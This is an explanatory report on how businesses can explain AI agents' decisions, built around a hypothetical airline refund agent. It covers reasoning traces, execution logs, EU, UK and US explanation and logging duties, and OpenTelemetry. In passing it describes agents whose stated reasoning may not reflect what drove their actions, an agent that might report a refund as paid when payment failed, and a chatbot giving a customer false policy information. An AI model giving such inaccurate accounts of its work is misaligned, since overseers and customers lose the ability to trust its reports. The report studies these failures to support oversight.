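# Explaining the decisions of AI agents in business operations: how far reasoning traces can be used

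## What an agent's decision is and what records it leaves

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over several steps by calling software tools and reading what they return. Companies use agents to answer customers, pay refunds, change bookings, handle insurance claims and alter live computer systems. Eventually a customer who lost out, a manager, an auditor or a regulator asks why an agent did what it did. Many current models write out a passage of reasoning before they act, and companies often offer that passage as the answer. How well it explains the agent's decision depends on what the passage is and on what other records the agent leaves.

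Some of the most detailed figures on the use of agents come from finance. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, a UK regulator, asked firms detailed questions about agents for the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), and 105 answered. Of those, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 80% had deployed agents and 46% had agents that carry out actions within predefined rules, but only 2% gave agents broad autonomy. Agents were used for automated customer communications at 16% of firms, or 34% including planned use. They are rarer in work closer to critical operations, meaning business processes whose failure would seriously harm customers, the firm or services that others depend on. No more than 9% of firms used agents, or expected to within a year, for tasks such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving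 customer outcomes. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the results describe the participating firms, not the whole sector.

### A refund, step by step

An imaginary airline has two refund rules. It refunds a ticket if the passenger asks within 24 hours of booking, or at any time if the passenger has insurance and is ill. A passenger who booked 30 hours ago writes that she is ill and wants her money back. She has insurance, so the airline owes her a refund.

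An agent handles the request. The airline's software has given the model instructions that include the refund rules and a list of tools, one to look up a booking and another to pay a refund. The software adds the passenger's message to this text. The model reads all of it and generates some reasoning, in which it states that it needs the booking details, followed by a tool call, a short structured piece of text that names a tool and supplies its inputs. The model cannot open the booking database itself, so the software reads the call, runs the look-up and adds the result, called the tool output, to the text the model reads next. This output shows the time of booking and the insurance. The model then generates more text, first stating that the 24-hour window has passed and then writing a message to the passenger that refuses the refund.

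That is one run, an agent's attempt at one task from the request to the outcome. In longer tasks, the agent repeats the same loop many more times.

The reason the agent wrote is true, since 30 hours is more than 24. The decision is wrong all the same. If *h* is the number of hours since booking, the two rules together come to this:

refund due: *h* ≤ 24, or (insured and ill)

refusal correct: *h* > 24, and not (insured and ill)

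A refusal requires both conditions in the second line, but the agent's reasoning covers only *h* > 24. The reasoning contains no false statements, so checking only for those would miss the omission.

Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, write a run as a sequence of states, actions and observations, which they call a trajectory:

*τ* = (*s*₀, *a*₀, *o*₀, *s*₁, *a*₁, *o*₁, …, *s*ₙ)

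Here *s* is the agent's internal state at a given step, *a* is the action it takes and *o* is what it observes as a result. For a language model, the state is in practice mostly text. In the refund case, *s*₀ is the instructions plus the passenger's message, *a*₀ is the look-up call and *o*₀ is the booking record. State *s*₁ is all of that text, and *a*₁ is the refusal. The reasoning has no separate symbol. Once written, it becomes part of the text that the model goes on reading, so it could affect what comes next.

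In these terms, an agent's decision is the choice of one action in one state. At *s*₁ the model could have paid the refund, asked for a doctor's note, passed the case to a member of staff or refused. But the passenger will ask about the outcome, which depends on the whole sequence. If the look-up had returned an old copy of the booking with no insurance on it, the agent would have refused in the same words, and the explanation would be the faulty database that produced *o*₀ rather than anything the model did at *s*₁.

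### Why scores for input features do not carry over

Research on explaining AI decisions developed around single predictions, which are simpler than an agent's run. A model takes an input *x*, such as a loan application, and returns a prediction *y* = *f*(*x*), such as "reject". To explain the prediction, researchers score each feature of the input by how much it contributed. Two standard methods are SHAP, which divides a prediction into contributions from each feature, and LIME, which fits a simple model that approximates the complex one near a single case.

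These methods can work well on the kind of model they were designed for. Chaduvula and colleagues applied them to classifiers that sort job advertisements into IT and non-IT posts, then perturbed the data to see whether the ranking of influential words changed. The correlation between the rankings before and after, where 1 means an identical order, was 0.86 for a simple statistical classifier and 0.61 for a small neural network. Even for classifiers, then, the stability of an explanation depends on the model.

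With an agent, there is something different to explain. Scores for the refusal at *s*₁ would cover every word the model had read by then, including words it had just written. They might mark the booking time as influential, but they would not show why the agent looked up the booking or whether the record it got back was correct. In *XABPs*, a paper on explaining automated business processes, Fettke, Fournier and colleagues list related shortcomings of existing methods, which cannot express the constraints of a process, such as a refund rule, and do not reflect which activities causally depend on which.

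The refund case poses another difficulty because the error was an omission. If the insurance played no part in the refusal, its score would be close to zero, and a reader checking the most influential features would not find it. Only someone who already knew the second refund rule would think to look for it.

Chaduvula and colleagues think the scores can still help explain a single step if they come with the actions open to the agent, the state in which it chose and some way of combining the steps into an account of the run. But when the researchers studied agents on an airline customer-service benchmark, the scores did not reliably identify the fault in a particular failed run.

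### The records a run leaves

The file on a case like this one can contain four kinds of text. Their origins involve two companies: the provider, which supplies the model, and the deployer, here the airline, which uses the model in its own operations.

| Record | What produces it | When | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution log | The software around the model | As each event happens | The request, the look-up call, the booking record showing the insurance, the refusal, and the time of each |
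| Reasoning trace, also called the chain of thought | The model | Before it answers or acts | A passage noting that the 24-hour window has passed |
| Reasoning summary | The provider's system, from the reasoning trace | Once there is reasoning to shorten | A line about checking the refund window |
| After-the-fact account | A model | After the action, when someone asks why | A reply telling the passenger that she applied too late |

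The execution log is the only one of these with support from outside the model, and that support varies from entry to entry. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) sorts the contents of a run into user queries, tool inputs, tool outputs, reflections, errors and final responses. It separates tool inputs from tool outputs because the agent writes the inputs, whereas the outputs come from its environment. If an agent closes a case by calling a tool with the input "reason: outside refund window", that phrase will look like a fact about the case in the company's systems, although it is a claim by the model. The insurance entry, by contrast, came from the booking database and would be the same whatever the model had written.

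Vineis and colleagues use "execution trace" for a record that includes the agent's reflections as well as observable events. Other papers may use the term differently, so readers have to check whether it covers the reasoning text. In the table, an execution log contains only observable events: messages, tool calls, tool outputs, approvals and times.

A reasoning trace has one advantage over an explanation written afterwards, which is that it could have influenced the refusal. The model writes the trace before it acts and reads it when selecting the action. But a passage that comes before an action need not have caused it, and experiments give mixed grounds for trusting traces. Chaduvula and colleagues describe traces as self-reported and call them "necessary but insufficient" because they make a run legible but can diverge from what drove the behaviour, especially when tool results or changes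 to the agent's memory dominate the later steps.

A reasoning summary is further removed from the agent's decision than the original reasoning trace. It may leave out the sentence that mattered, and a deployer that never receives the original trace cannot tell whether it did.

The after-the-fact account looks the most like an explanation but has the weakest connection to the event. When the passenger writes back to ask why, the model generates a reply much as it generates any other. It can read the conversation and perhaps its earlier reasoning, depending on how the deployer built the system, but it has no record of the computation that selected the refusal. People can also write a different kind of account from the run's log, with or without software to help. Vineis and colleagues' framework does this, and it counts a task requirement as met only where it can point to a log entry that supports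 the claim.

### Levels of explanation

What a company can say about an action falls into four levels, each of which needs something that the one before it did not.

The lowest is an account of events, a statement of what the agent saw and did that the execution log supports. In the refund case, the account would be that the passenger reported that she was ill, the look-up returned a 30-hour-old booking with insurance, and the agent refused the refund and never called the refund tool. Comparing this account with the airline's two rules shows that the decision was wrong and that the passenger should get her money back, without requiring a theory of the model.

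The stated reason is the ground for the action that the agent gives in its reasoning trace or in a later account. Here it is the expired 24-hour window. This suggests that the agent applied the first rule and stopped, but does not establish it. The model may have skipped the insurance entry, misread the second rule, or acted on some other line in its instructions about keeping refunds down, and the trace would look the same in each case. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it identifies what actually produced the action, whether or not it sounds convincing. In this case, the agent's reason is true but its decision is wrong, and it is unknown whether the reason is faithful.

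Putting a stated reason in a structured format does not make it stronger evidence of why an agent made a decision. Fettke and colleagues illustrate their proposals with an agent that evaluates potential suppliers. It gives one bid a score of 4.05 against a threshold of 5.0, flags it for escalation and returns a structured explanation of the score. The agent that scored the bid also wrote the explanation, so a supplier who reads it has only the agent's own account of why the bid lost marks.

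A tested reason is a ground that someone has checked by changing it and observing whether the action changes. The airline could rerun the case with a booking 20 hours old. If the agent now pays, the refusal depended on the elapsed time. The airline could also remove the insurance from the booking record. If the agent still refuses in the same way, the insurance made no visible difference, which is the defect the airline needs to know about. A reason can pass such a test without being a good one. The expired window may well have caused the refusal, but the passenger would still be owed her refund.

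The deepest kind of explanation is an account of mechanism, which describes the computation inside the model that produced the action. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, can trace some behaviours to particular internal components, but Chaduvula and colleagues observe that this work still concentrates on a single step of inference. A firm that reaches a model only through its provider's interface also cannot inspect the model's internals, and in the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 63% of responding financial firms used workflows built on outside companies' models. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records the view of participating regulated firms that the traditional emphasis on understanding how a model's inputs map to its outputs was not tenable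 or fully effective for increasingly complex models. Several wanted more weight on testing, monitoring and guardrails. These firms have an interest in lighter validation, so their view is not neutral evidence, though it is consistent with the state of the research.

Full transparency means having an account of events, tested reasons and an account of mechanism for every step of a run. The definition leaves out stated reasons because testing either turns them into tested reasons or gives grounds to discard them. The standard is strict because it covers every step, and even the short refund run has two actions to account for, the look-up and the refusal.

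*Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues) lists what people might want to see in an agent: its goals, beliefs about the world, plans, memory, policies, tool inputs and outputs, and outcomes. A deployer can log the tool inputs and outputs and the outcomes directly, and can store the written policies and any memory the agent keeps as text. Goals, beliefs and plans are harder to record, because the log holds only what the model wrote about them and the behaviour from which an observer might infer them. A claim that the agent "believed" the passenger had no right to a refund therefore needs support from a test or an account of the mechanism.

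## Who is owed an explanation and what it must contain

The passenger, the employee who handles her complaint, an internal reviewer and a judge may all ask why the airline's agent refused the refund. Each needs a different answer, and some have more legal power than others to demand one.

The customer wants to know whether she can contest the decision. For that she needs the rule the airline applied, the facts about her that it used and a way to reach a person who can change the outcome. A description of the model's internal computation would not help her. The most useful thing the airline could tell her is that insured passengers who are ill can get a refund even after 24 hours, because she could then spot the mistake herself.

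The employee who takes over the case needs to know what has happened so far and what is left to do, including that the agent looked up the booking, refused the passenger's request and paid nothing. An account of events gives her nearly all of that. The reasoning trace might save her time, but it could also pass the agent's mistake on to her. For example, she might read that the 24-hour window has passed, check the booking, find that this is true and confirm the refusal.

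An internal reviewer, such as an auditor or a risk manager, needs to know whether the agent followed the firm's rules and whether the same fault affects other cases. If the agent overlooks insurance every time, the airline has a much bigger problem than one wrongly refused passenger. A single trace cannot show whether the fault is repeated, so the reviewer needs reasons that have been tested and a search through similar runs.

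A regulator or court asks whether the firm obeyed the law and can prove it. Unlike the others, it can often compel the firm to hand over material the firm would rather keep private, including a stored reasoning trace.

Most of the legal duties to explain are owed to customers and regulators, while employees and reviewers depend largely on whatever explanation the firm chooses to give them.

### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

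Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, people have the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A firm may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. A firm that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Under Article 15(1)(h), the person can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

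Lawyers long disagreed about whether those words require a general description of the system or an explanation of one person's result. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that they give a genuine right to an explanation of both the mechanism and the result. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough. When she asked for the logic behind the assessment, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score indicating very good credit, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

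An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought the company should disclose the customer's data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the company would also have to list scores it had calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers.

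The Court of Justice set a different standard, under which a firm must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" in using a person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and the person must be able to tell which of their data the firm used. The Court derived this from the purpose of the right to an explanation, since people cannot effectively contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it. It added that a system's complexity does not excuse a firm from explaining.

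A firm cannot meet this duty merely by handing over a formula or describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores*, a commentary on the judgment, objects that experts need the formula before they can condense it into something consumers understand. The objection has some force for credit scores, where the formula may be short enough to analyse, but the Court did not forbid firms to disclose the formula. For an agent, the nearest equivalent would be the model's billions of numerical weights, which nobody can yet condense into an explanation of why a particular refund was refused.

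The Court also said that, in a profiling case such as this one, the national court could find it sufficient for the firm to tell the person how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to a tested reason, but it is an option rather than a requirement. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the case, uses similarly cautious wording and notes that the national court must decide the dispute itself.

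For reasoning traces, the important words are "actually applied". Dun & Bradstreet had supplied an account of its scoring that did not match the assessment behind the refusal. The Court of Justice held that if the two results differed, the company had to explain the difference. A plausible account of some other process is not enough, and an agent's reasoning trace may be such an account because it gives only a stated reason.

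A firm that only forwarded the trace would therefore risk failing the duty, because a long trace resembles the step-by-step description that the Court rejected, and even a short one may not describe what the agent actually applied. The firm can still use the trace to help decide which rule and which facts to test, but it should base the explanation on its rules, the execution log and the results of those tests.

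The passenger might be able to obtain parts of the trace as her personal data, whether or not they explain the refusal. Article 15 also gives people a copy of the personal data a firm processes about them, and the Court treated a credit profile that a company had generated itself as open to access. By the same logic, a stored trace that describes the passenger as ill and outside the refund window probably contains her personal data.

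### Trade secrets and reasoning that the provider withholds

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that it did not have to tell the customer more because doing so would reveal a trade secret. Austrian law supported this position, as it generally denied access to personal data where access would compromise a business secret. The Court of Justice held that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A firm that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data must give the material to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. Secrecy should not be a reason to refuse the person all information.

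Suppose the airline's instructions to its agent include a confidential line about keeping refunds down. If that line contributed to the refusal, the airline cannot leave it out of its explanation just by calling it a secret. It would have to show the instructions to the authority, which would decide whether the line must be disclosed.

The case is harder when a model provider withholds the reasoning. The passenger's claim is normally against the airline, which decides how to use her data, but an airline that received only a reasoning summary has no trace to submit. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, the authority can also demand information from a processor, a company that handles personal data on another's behalf. A model provider will often be a processor, so the authority may be able to ask it directly for any trace it has kept. The provider could argue that the trace is a trade secret, but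 it would have to show that the trace is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and has been reasonably protected.

If the airline cannot obtain the trace, it still has a duty to explain the decision from the records and tests it controls. This is a good reason not to base an explanation on text that a supplier can withhold.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems, gives a person a separate right to obtain from the deployer clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the deployer based the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission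 publishes the current wording in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers some decisions that Article 22 of the GDPR may not. If a bank employee reads an agent's recommendation and then rejects a loan, a person made the decision, but Article 86 can still apply because she based it on the agent's output. The line between the two laws is not sharp, since the Court of Justice held in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment that a credit score can itself be an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it.

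Article 86 also does not apply where another EU law already provides the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, reads this as a reference to the GDPR, so that the AI Act's right matters only where the GDPR gives a person no explanation. On this reading, a loan applicant would rely on the GDPR if an agent rejected the application by itself, but may need Article 86 if an employee rejected it on an agent's advice.

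The list in Annex III is much narrower than the range of jobs companies give to agents. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that it includes systems for assessing creditworthiness, for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, and for recruiting or managing workers. The list does not mention customer refunds, booking changes or insurance claims, although an agent that handles claims might fall under one of the entries if it also did other work.

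Article 86 also excludes the list's entry on critical infrastructure, which covers AI systems intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A household that loses power because such a system fails therefore has no right to an explanation under Article 86, although the Act's rules on reporting serious incidents may apply.

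It is not entirely clear when people can start using this right. In July 2026, a law known as the AI Omnibus amended the EU AI Act and postponed most duties for high-risk systems. The general date of application stayed at 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The amended text in Osborne Clarke's copy postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so as the amended text is worded, it has applied since 2 August 2026.

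But the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes that the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk until those rules apply, so Article 86 does not yet cover any system. A rejected applicant could answer that Annex III already lists credit assessment, and that legislators could have named the right to an explanation among the exceptions if they had wanted to postpone it. Both arguments are reasonable, so a lender that uses agents now would be unwise to assume it has no duty to explain until December 2027.

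A reasoning trace adds little when a firm has to explain the role of the system. The execution log should show whether the agent made the decision, recommended it or only collected documents, and whether an employee approved it. The trace can help explain the main elements of the decision by pointing to facts the agent may have relied on. It does not satisfy the duty to explain on its own, because it may name the wrong elements, and an explanation that does so is hardly meaningful.

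### Duties to keep logs

The AI Act also requires firms to keep records that they or an authority can use later. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, deployers of high-risk systems must keep the systems' automatically generated logs for at least six months, unless other law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep these logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires. Providers have the same six-month minimum under Article 19, which is reproduced in DATUREX's *Automatically generated logs*.

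In the Act, "provider" does not only mean the company that supplies a model. A bank that builds a lending agent around a bought-in model and puts it into service under its own name may be both the system's provider and its deployer, and so have the duties of both. For Annex III systems, both sets of duties start on 2 December 2027.

Each duty covers only logs under the firm's control. These provisions do not mention reasoning text, and a deployer cannot keep reasoning traces that its model provider never sends it. A trace could not replace the execution log, but if the deployer's own software automatically saves traces alongside the tool calls, the safer reading is that the deployer must keep them too.

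Article 26 will also help customers and the people who oversee the system. Customers will have a right to know that a high-risk system is making or assisting with decisions about them; otherwise, few would think to ask for an explanation. Deployers will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, who can hardly do that work without some account of what the system did.

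### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22, on automated decisions, with Articles 22A to 22D. These took effect in February 2026. The old rule prohibited significant decisions made solely by automated means, with a few exceptions. The new rules generally allow them if the firm provides safeguards. The firm must give the people affected information about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

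A decision counts as solely automated if no person is meaningfully involved in making it. Refusals are probably still solely automated if an employee approves them all without looking at the cases. To show meaningful involvement, a firm needs evidence of what the employee saw and whether she could have decided differently. An agent's trace does not provide this evidence, since it records nothing about the employee's work. If the trace was all she saw, it may even count against the firm.

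A trace has the same limited use in the UK as in the EU for meeting the duty to inform the customer. UK law still gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of these decisions. UK courts may take account of *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, but it does not bind them, so the requirement to describe what the system "actually applied" is less firmly established in the UK.

In a January 2026 report on agentic AI, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, stressed that organisations remain responsible for how the agents they use handle personal data. It also warned that agents could increase the number of automated decisions and make it harder for people to see what happens to their data. The report explores future developments and is not binding guidance, but given the ICO's position, a firm could hardly excuse a missing explanation by citing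 an agent's independence.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The United States has no general federal right to an explanation of automated decisions, but lenders have long had a duty to explain refusals of credit, whether a person or a machine makes the decision. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender to notify an applicant of its decision, usually within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses credit, it must either give its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. Citing its internal policies or her failure to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

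The official commentary on the regulation requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the commentary suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help them. The notice can therefore be much shorter than an explanation under the GDPR.

A reasoning trace can help to draft such a notice, but it cannot show that the notice is accurate. An agent that reviews a loan application might write that the applicant's income is too low and her employment too recent, and software could copy both reasons into a letter within seconds. If the agent would have refused her even with a higher income and ten years in the same job, the lender would have sent specific reasons, as the regulation requires, but the wrong ones.

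Regulation B distinguishes statistically validated credit-scoring systems from all others, which it calls judgmental. A language-model agent that assesses an applicant's file would probably count as judgmental unless the lender had validated it as a scoring system. For judgmental systems, the commentary requires the lender's reasons to relate to factors actually reviewed by "the person making the decision", a phrase that was not written with agents in mind. An execution log can show which documents the agent received, but not which of them affected its decision.

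The regulation also requires lenders to keep applications and the recorded information used to evaluate them, for 25 months in the case of consumer credit. These records may well include a stored trace if the agent wrote and used it while assessing the application.

In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for Regulation B, took the view that a lender may not use an algorithm so complex that the lender cannot give specific and accurate reasons. In a second circular in 2023, it added that a lender may not pick the nearest reason from a sample form if that reason does not reflect the decision. The Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should check whether each circular still stands before citing it. Withdrawing a circular would not remove the duty, however, because the regulation itself requires specific reasons and its official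 commentary requires them to be accurate.

### Liability for what an agent tells a customer

A company can also be liable for an agent's statements even if no one explains how the agent produced them. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's website chatbot had told a passenger that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The airline's policy did not allow this, and it refused his claim. According to the British Columbia tribunal that decided the case, Air Canada suggested in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, found negligent misrepresentation and awarded the passenger about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

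The decision came from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts, but it shows what evidence matters in such a dispute. The passenger had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and the airline was responsible for the information on its website. The airline would have owed him the same money whatever a reasoning trace showed about how the chatbot reached its answer.

### Whether these laws cover the refused refund

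The passenger's refund request is not an application for credit, so Regulation B does not apply, and Annex III of the AI Act does not list refunds. Her best route to an explanation is the GDPR or its UK counterpart. The agent used her personal data and refused her request without involving any employee, so the remaining question is whether the refusal had a legal or similarly significant effect.

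There is a good argument that it did. Guidelines from the EU's data-protection authorities treat an effect on someone's rights under a contract as a legal effect, and the airline's own rules entitled her to the money. The airline could reply that the agent failed to honour her rights but did not change them, because she can still claim the refund. It could add that the price of one ticket is not significant for most people.

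*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* weakens the argument about price, because the contract in that case would have cost only €10 a month and the Court never suggested that this was too little to matter. But neither side had asked the Court to decide that point, and the customer was refused the contract altogether. The passenger's claim is therefore arguable but not certain. Since the airline would have to reconsider her case anyway if she complained, it has little to gain from contesting her right to an explanation.

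If the refusal does fall under these rules, the passenger's illness creates a further difficulty because health data receive special protection. Article 22(4) of the GDPR allows solely automated decisions based on such data only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest laid down in law, and it requires suitable safeguards in either case. The UK has kept similar limits. The airline's second refund rule depends on whether the passenger is ill, so an agent would have to use health data to apply it correctly. The airline could ask for her explicit consent or send such claims to an employee who really decides them.

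If the passenger has a right to an explanation, the airline must tell her that it used the time of her booking, that it should also have considered her insurance and illness, and, if tests confirm it, that the agent ignored them. Sending her the trace would not be enough, because it mentions only the 24-hour rule. The refund policy would not be enough either, because it contains both rules, and she would be entitled to know which the agent applied, which may have been only one.

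She does not need that answer to get her money back. As in *Moffatt*, her claim depends on facts outside the model, here the airline's rules, her insurance and proof that she was ill.

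## Recording a run so that it can be explained later

The passenger may not complain for several weeks. By then the airline may have rewritten its refund policy, updated her booking and moved its agent to a newer model. To explain the refusal, the airline needs copies of what the agent read and did, which it can only make during the run.

### What to keep

| What to save | What the airline cannot establish without it |
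|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Which model to rerun, and whether a change of model explains different results in similar cases |
| Full text of the agent's instructions | Whether they included both refund rules, or a line about keeping refunds down |
| Refund policy in force | Whether the refusal broke the airline's own rules on that day |
| Tool inputs | Whether the agent looked up the right booking |
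| Tool outputs | Whether the agent misjudged a correct record or received a faulty one |
| Retrieved documents | Which version of a help page or contract the agent read |
| Stored memory | Whether a note from an earlier conversation affected this one |
| Permissions and available tools | Whether the agent could have paid the refund or passed the case to staff |
| Human approvals | Whether an employee reviewed the case, and what she saw |
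| Times | Whether an approval or a policy change came before the action or after it |

The instructions and the policy need separate entries because they can differ. Suppose the airline adds the illness rule on Monday but nobody updates the agent's instructions until Friday. A refusal on Wednesday breaks the policy even though the agent followed its instructions, and a reviewer who has only one of the two texts will misjudge what went wrong.

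The events of a run don't show why the agent was permitted to act as it did. According to Fettke and colleagues, explanations of a business process should cover why an AI may act without a human in the loop and why it escalates a case only after three attempts. To explain such permissions, the airline needs a record of who authorized the agent to refuse refunds, when, and within what limits.

The text the model receives can also differ from the text the airline's software sends. In long conversations, software may replace older messages with a summary to save space. If that summary left out the insurance, the agent would refuse without having that fact, so the log has to include the shortened version. The provider can remove material too. OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models describes several situations in which its interface drops earlier reasoning from a conversation and includes a notice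 in the response giving the cause. The airline should save those notices.

Recorded settings can mislead in a similar way. OpenAI lets developers change a model's reasoning effort partway through a conversation, but responses still report the original setting. A log that copies this field will be wrong after the change unless it also records the change.

### How to save it

Logging starts before the agent goes live. The airline numbers every version of its instructions, policy and tool list and keeps the full texts, since a version number is useless if the text it refers to has been overwritten. It also lists the agent's components and the supplier of each.

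When a request arrives, the software creates an identifier for the run, attaches it to every event and passes it to any outside service the agent uses. Before each call to the model, it saves the exact text it is about to send, and afterwards it saves the whole response. When the model calls a tool, the software saves the request before carrying it out and the output afterwards. If the system crashes during a refund, an investigator can then see from the saved request that the money may have gone out. Saving the request only after carrying it out could leave no entry, which would suggest that nobody tried to pay.

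When an employee is asked to approve an action, the software saves what she saw, the choices she had, and her decision. It should take the final outcome from the system responsible for it, here the payment system, because an agent can write that it has paid a refund when the payment failed.

The agent should not have permission to change the log. The airline can also compute a hash of each entry, a short code that changes if anyone edits the entry, and store the hashes somewhere else.

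### The log of the refused refund

At the start of the run, the airline's software saves the model version, the instructions (version 12) and the refund policy (version 7), which contains both rules. It also records that the agent is allowed to look up bookings and to pay refunds of up to €500 without approval. The events follow.

| Time | Event | Saved content | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | Request | She is ill and wants a refund for booking K7Q | Passenger |
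| 14:02:11 | Model call | Full text sent; reasoning summary: "Looking up the booking" | Airline's software; provider |
| 14:02:13 | Tool input | Look up booking K7Q | Agent |
| 14:02:14 | Tool output | Booked the previous day at 08:02; insurance: yes | Booking database |
| 14:02:14 | Model call | Full text sent; reasoning summary: "Checking the refund window" | Airline's software; provider |
| 14:02:18 | Message | Refusal, because more than 24 hours have passed | Agent |
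| 14:02:18 | End of run | No refund paid; no approval requested | Airline's software; payment system |

These lines rule out several explanations, because they show that the database returned the insurance information, the policy in force covered illness, and the agent had authority to pay. The log does not show why the model refused the refund despite the insurance. Only the second summary bears on this, and that model may not have written it.

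The last column shows which entries come from the agent itself and so need support from elsewhere.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions

The airline can record all this in an existing format from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common ways for software to report what it is doing. The format's basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start time, an end time and a set of named attributes. Engineers call a group of linked spans a trace, but this kind of trace is an execution log, not a reasoning trace.

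The project has been extending its conventions to generative AI. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define a span for each call in which a model generates a response or requests a tool, and recommend naming it after the type of operation and the model. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* add spans for agents, including one for creating an agent. With shared names, the airline could search several suppliers' records for every call to one model without first translating each supplier's terms.

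The conventions are still changing. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, describes how successive versions added tool calls, document retrieval and reasoning tokens, the units of text a model generates while reasoning. In June 2026 the project moved the conventions into a separate repository. According to Wang (2026), writing for the software vendor TrueFoundry, they were still marked "Development" and had no official release as of 21 August 2026. A company that adopts them should save the version it used with each log. Otherwise, if a later version renames an attribute, a search across two years of logs could miss the runs recorded under the other name, with no warning.

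A larger problem for explanations is that the usual tools may not record the content of prompts and responses. In Greptime's example, which uses OpenTelemetry's add-on for OpenAI's software library, the developer has to switch this on explicitly. Otherwise, the airline would know that a model call took place and how long it lasted, but not that the booking record showed insurance. Leaving out the content by default is sensible for privacy, and the log would still be good enough for monitoring speed and cost, but it could not explain the refusal. The airline would probably also need its own attributes for the refund policy and human approvals, since the conventions mainly describe technical operations.

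### The Minimal Explanation Packet

A long run can produce thousands of log entries, but most people who ask about a decision need only a few of them. Chaduvula and colleagues propose a Minimal Explanation Packet, which combines an explanation with the evidence for it and "verification signals", which are checks on how reliable the explanation is. Raza and colleagues describe the packet as a standardised record that runs from the system's design specifications to the outcome.

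In Chaduvula and colleagues' example of an airline booking agent, the explanation is a record linking the agent's reasoning steps to its actions. The evidence includes the user's request, the inputs and outputs of each tool, retrieved documents and changes to the agent's memory. The checks consist of replaying the run and making yes-or-no judgements about it, such as whether the agent used its tools correctly.

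For the refused refund, the explanation might be that the agent applied the 24-hour rule and ignored the illness rule. The evidence would be version 7 of the policy, the passenger's message, the booking record and the refusal. To check the explanation, the airline would rerun the case with a more recent booking, and again with the insurance removed. Until it has done both, it can include only a stated reason in the packet and should label it as one.

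The checks distinguish a packet from a well-written letter, but they vary in quality. Chaduvula and colleagues had a language model judge 50 runs of an airline customer-service agent against six criteria. It flagged inconsistent tracking of facts in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones, so that flag is somewhat informative. It flagged poor recovery from errors in 68% of both groups, so a packet that presented this flag as a sign of failure would mislead its reader. They also gave the judge only the recorded run, so it could not have detected an event that the log omitted.

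### What a deployer receives of the reasoning trace

The provider largely determines whether a packet can include the agent's actual reasoning. OpenAI and Anthropic both withhold the raw reasoning traces of the models they host.

OpenAI's interface returns the number of reasoning tokens, for which the customer pays, but not their text. A deployer can request a reasoning summary in its settings. When OpenAI does not store the conversation, the response also contains the reasoning in encrypted form. The deployer cannot read this, but sends it back with the next call so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning.

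*Thinking*, Anthropic's guide for developers, describes a similar arrangement. No setting returns the raw trace, and the full reasoning comes only as an encrypted "signature". The readable text is a summary written by a different model, and the model that does the work never receives it. The summary therefore could not have influenced the refusal, although the raw trace could have. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas, but a deployer cannot check this without the raw trace.

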